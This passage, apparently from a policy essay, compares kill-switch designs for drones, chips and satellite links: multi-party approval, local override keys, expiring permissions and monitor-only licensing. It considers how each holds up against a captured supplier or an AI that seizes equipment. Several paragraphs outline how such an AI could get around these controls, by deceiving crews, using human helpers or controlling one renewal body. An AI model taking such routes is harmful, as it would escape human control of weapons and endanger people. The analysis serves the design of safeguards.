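| Who must approve | Wrongful cut-off goes ahead | Necessary cut-off fails |
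|---|---|---|
| One body | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two bodies | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three bodies | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Requiring two approvals to disable equipment protects an army much better against a captured supplier, but nearly doubles the chance that people fail to stop an AI. Requiring approval from any two of three bodies protects well against both risks, provided the bodies fail independently. If all three ask the same AI for advice, the extra approvals add little protection.

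Choosing the three bodies is also difficult. The obvious candidates are the supplier, its home government and the army using the equipment. With those three, SpaceX and Washington could together cut off Ukraine, which is close to what Ukrainians suspect happened in October 2026. Replacing one of them with an allied government would help but be slower, and SpaceX or Washington might not accept it.

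Engineers could build the approval rule into a drone or chip, so that the device obeyed a stop command only with two valid signatures. This would not work for a satellite link, because SpaceX can deny service without sending a command, by not carrying the traffic. A second body's refusal to approve the cutoff would therefore have only legal force.

A local override, such as a physical key, would let soldiers beside the equipment keep it working after a remote cut-off. If an AI had seized an unattended vehicle, nobody would be there to turn the key, and the cut-off would work. But if the AI had human helpers or had deceived the crew, they could turn the key for it, and so could an enemy who captured the equipment. The override also cannot restore a satellite signal or help a drone already in the air.

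With controls that expire, by contrast, equipment stops unless somebody renews its permission. If each renewal lasted 30 days and arrived daily, a ten-day interruption like the one in October 2026 would not ground any drones for lack of permission, though they would still lose any satellite link they needed. But an AI that seized the drones could use them for up to 30 days. Shortening the period to one day would reduce that time, but it would also let a captured supplier ground the army's drones within a day by withholding renewals.

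Expiring permissions could be safer for an army if either of two bodies were able to renew them. The equipment would stop only if both refused, so one captured supplier could not disarm the army. But an AI that controlled either body could keep its own weapons running.

A supplier could also monitor equipment without being able to stop it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a form of chip licensing that gives an outside body visibility but no power to veto. Such a body could warn that chips or vehicles were behaving strangely. If it were captured, it could not disarm anybody, but it could spy on the army or raise false alarms. To stop the machines, somebody would have to reach them and switch them off by hand, which is practical in a data centre but mostly impossible with a drone in flight.
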